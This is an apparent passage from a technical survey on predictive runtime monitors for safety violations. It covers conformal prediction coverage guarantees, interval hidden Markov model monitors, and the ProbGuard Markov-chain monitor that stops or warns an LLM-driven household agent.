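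Testing avoids the problem because it evaluates only the trained network. Cairoli and colleagues used 10,000 independent test sequences, which is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate each network's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Conformal prediction with 99 traces

Split conformal prediction also works with a finished network of any size. It replaces the single verdict with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With 99 traces held out for calibration, it works as follows:

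1. Give each calibration trace a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network's risk score is 0.2, the nonconformity score is 0.2 for a safe trace and 0.8 for an unsafe one.
2. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil 0.95 \times (99+1)\rceil = 95$, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new trace, keep every label whose nonconformity score would be at most 0.7. These are the labels to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3.

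A new trace with a risk score of 0.2 gets the set {safe}, one with 0.85 gets {unsafe}, and one with 0.4 gets {safe, unsafe}. A cautious monitor raises an alarm unless the set is {safe}.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new trace comes from the same source as the calibration traces, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is therefore among the lowest 95 with probability 95%, and in that case the set contains the correct label. The argument requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the traces is equally likely. The guarantee also holds for a poor network, but many of its sets contain both labels and so don't indicate which one is correct.

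A 95% coverage level can be too low. The two-step helicopter monitor was correct on 99.84% of test sequences, yet its sets contained the correct label only 94.97% of the time, as intended. Because so few verdicts were wrong, nearly 5% of the sets must have been empty. This happens when the cutoff is low. At a cutoff of 0.01, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 99% to enter the set, and often neither label reaches that. Engineers should therefore choose a coverage level at least as high as the network's accuracy, or they will get alarms on traces that the network classifies correctly.

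Cairoli and colleagues also use the calibration scores to reject doubtful verdicts. For each label, they calculate the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the label's own. A verdict is more reliable if this share is high for the predicted label and low for the other. A simple classifier, trained on the network's errors, then learns which combinations of the two shares to reject. For the pendulum, it rejected 10% of the verdicts, including 81 of the 91 missed alarms. If every rejection triggered an alarm, 10 misses would remain, but there would be up to 857 additional false alarms. Calculating the two shares takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than producing the verdict.

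### What an average of 95% leaves open

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new traces. Engineers calibrate a monitor once, and the set they use may give coverage well below 95%. A PAC guarantee bounds the probability of drawing such a bad set by $\delta$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also points out that average coverage alone does not ensure that a given calibration set will probably produce coverage near 95%.

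For split conformal prediction, the variation is known exactly. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of the true coverage for a calibration set of $n$ traces and a permitted error $\alpha$, if no scores are tied:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,\ \lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor\bigr).$$

With 99 calibration traces and $\alpha = 5\%$, the true coverage follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(95,5)$ distribution. Its mean is 95%, but the coverage is below 95% for about 44% of calibration sets and below 90% for 2.5%. With the 8,500 calibration sequences that Cairoli and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the coverage falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.24.

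The same distribution can provide a PAC guarantee. If the engineers take the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th, the probability that coverage falls below 95% is only 3.9%. If they keep the 95th, they can instead claim coverage of at least 91% with 95% confidence. A simpler bound by Vladimir Vovk, described in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), uses Hoeffding's inequality and gives only 83%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration traces are needed for a required confidence.

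Engineers could not bound the miss rate even if they knew the coverage exactly, because coverage, like the overall error rate, combines both kinds of error. They can instead calibrate on unsafe traces alone. With 99 of them, the conformal rule puts the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest risk score, so the monitor misses four of the 99. Its true miss rate is then 5% on average and exceeds 5% with a probability of 44%. The Neyman–Pearson method described earlier differs only in its larger safety margin. It permits only one miss, which reduces this probability to 3.9%.

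Coverage, like the error rate, can be worse in some conditions, such as rain, than in others. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines how to measure how far a method is from meeting the stronger requirement that coverage hold for each input. Overlapping windows cause another problem, because windows from one run are not exchangeable. Cairoli and colleagues found that coverage stayed close to its nominal level on such windows, but this is an empirical result for the six systems they studied.

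### Learning the hidden states first

A neural monitor must learn from labels alone how a system's past affects its future. Another approach is to learn a model of the system and calculate the risk from it, as the icy-road example did with a known model. Skurka and colleagues learn interval hidden Markov models. Their learner needs a list of possible states and transitions, and runs in which the simulator records the true states. It then estimates an interval for the probability of each transition.

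Each interval has two weights, which express how many observations its current bounds are worth. Suppose the learner has now seen $N$ further visits to a state, and a certain transition followed $k$ of them. With weight $n$, the bounds $l$ and $u$ of the interval become

$$l' = \frac{n\,l + k}{n + N}, \qquad u' = \frac{n\,u + k}{n + N}.$$

The learner uses the larger weight if the new frequencies fit the current intervals and the smaller one if they don't, so data that don't fit change the intervals more.

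On the icy road, the car drifts off a dry segment with probability 10%. If the learner starts with the interval from 1% to 99% and a larger weight of 10, and the car drifts off after 12 of 100 visits, the new interval runs from $(0.1+12)/110 = 11\%$ to $(9.9+12)/110 = 20\%$.

The monitor calculates the risk of a trace for the worst model that the intervals allow. After "dry, icy", that risk is 20%. At a threshold of 15%, the monitor raises an alarm, while an ordinary hidden Markov model with the observed frequency of 12% would not. The difference is largest for rare states. Suppose the car has been in a state three times and never drifted off. An ordinary model estimates the probability of drifting off as 0. Because 0 lies outside the starting interval, the interval learner uses its smaller weight. If that weight is 5, the upper bound is still $(5 \times 0.99)/(5+3) \approx 62\%$. The restart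 method from the section on queries finds the highest risk across all the allowed models in polynomial time.

### How cautious the intervals are

Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor does if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows, if the model has the same states as the system.

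Neither result gives a probability that the intervals are right after a finite number of runs. The intervals can become too narrow because their width shrinks roughly as $1/N$, while the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. If the learner in the example processes 10,000 visits in one batch, the interval is 0.1 percentage points wide, while the standard error is 0.3 points. The upper bound then has about a 39% chance of falling below the true 10%. The shortfall is tiny and would rarely change a verdict. But the monitor's conservatism comes mainly from states with few visits and is not a PAC guarantee. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality would provide one but would be wider.

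To reduce the width where it matters, the learner calculates the highest and lowest risk for each trace in a test set. If these are far apart, it restarts the simulator from states that could have produced the trace and collects more runs there. It stops when the average gap falls below a chosen limit. In one benchmark with two robots, this method produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states. In an airport benchmark, it made little difference.

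### A comparison on uneven terms

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ordinary hidden Markov model, a regression, and the neural conformal monitor of Cairoli and colleagues. The interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every threshold in all but one benchmark, a coarse version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables. Skurka and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from the two largest benchmarks. The interval monitor's false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. In the smaller robot benchmark, the ordinary Markov model underestimated the risk of almost half the traces, usually only slightly. The regression and the conformal monitor were much less accurate.

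Both error curves closely followed those of the ideal monitor. This is stronger evidence than the lower miss rate at the same threshold, since lowering the ideal monitor's threshold also lowers its miss rate.

The interval monitor was also the slowest. In the larger robot benchmark, the times were as follows:

| Monitor | Training | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interval Markov model, with targeted restarts | 110 s | 20 ms |
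| Ordinary Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Neural conformal monitor (on a graphics processor) | 345 s | 1.6 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |

Even 20 milliseconds is fast enough for ten verdicts per second. But the traces had only 12 steps, and longer traces and larger models take more time.

The comparison favours the Markov models in several ways. All methods used the same number of samples, but the Markov learners were given the possible states and transitions in advance and the true state at every step. The interval learner could also choose where to restart the simulator. The benchmarks are Markov models, so the Markov learners' hypothesis class contained the true model except in the coarse versions. The regression was linear and could not represent most of these risk functions.

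The conformal monitor was built for deterministic dynamics, but the benchmarks are random, which Skurka and colleagues give as the reason for its poor results. They do not specify whether they ran the end-to-end design or the two-step design, and only the two-step design learns from true states. The group behind the conformal monitor had proposed a monitor for random systems in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022), but it would not have been a ready replacement. In their tutorial *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), the version for random systems takes the full state as its input, and the tutorial covers partial observability only for deterministic systems.

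The experiments therefore show that knowing the states helps, but not that a Markov model would beat a neural network trained on the same traces and outcomes alone. A fairer test would include a network that estimates risks from individual random outcomes and also learns from the recorded states. For TaxiNet, the engineers would have to divide positions, headings, weather and runway markings into a finite list of states, and the convergence result would hold only if that list captured everything that affects the future.

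### Markov chains from the runs of agents

The state machines that Cho and colleagues learned from agent runs recorded which action follows which. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain and uses it to calculate the probability of a future violation. A person first chooses a few yes-or-no properties. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, the properties are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so the monitor can observe the state directly.

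The learner counts the transitions between states and adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, so that none of these gets probability zero. At runtime, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

*ProbGuard* includes a PAC analysis of how many runs are needed to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Learning the household agents' models would take 530 to 100,000 runs per model. The same guarantee is impractical for driving because the car remains in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, so small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the estimate. A weaker guarantee, for a single property, requires 185 to 1,016 runs. The lower figure is the number of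 runs that Hoeffding's inequality gives for estimating one probability.

The experiments used 30 runs per model, so none of the tested monitors has this guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 25 percentage points for a single probability estimated from that many runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is missing and present the results as a test of practical usefulness. Their analysis also assumes that the chosen state captures everything relevant about the past.

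Only the household agent uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of its runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. The last two columns below compare each monitor with these figures:

| Response, and the probability of staying safe that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
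| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Stopping runs at random would prevent unsafe runs and lose completed tasks in equal proportion. The monitors that stop the agent beat this by only 10 to 21 percentage points. A warning works much better, because the agent can still finish its task after a false alarm.

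The driving experiments used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, and the abstract of *ProbGuard* reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before it. The 38.66-second warning came at a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, but the warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and in three scenarios less than a second before.
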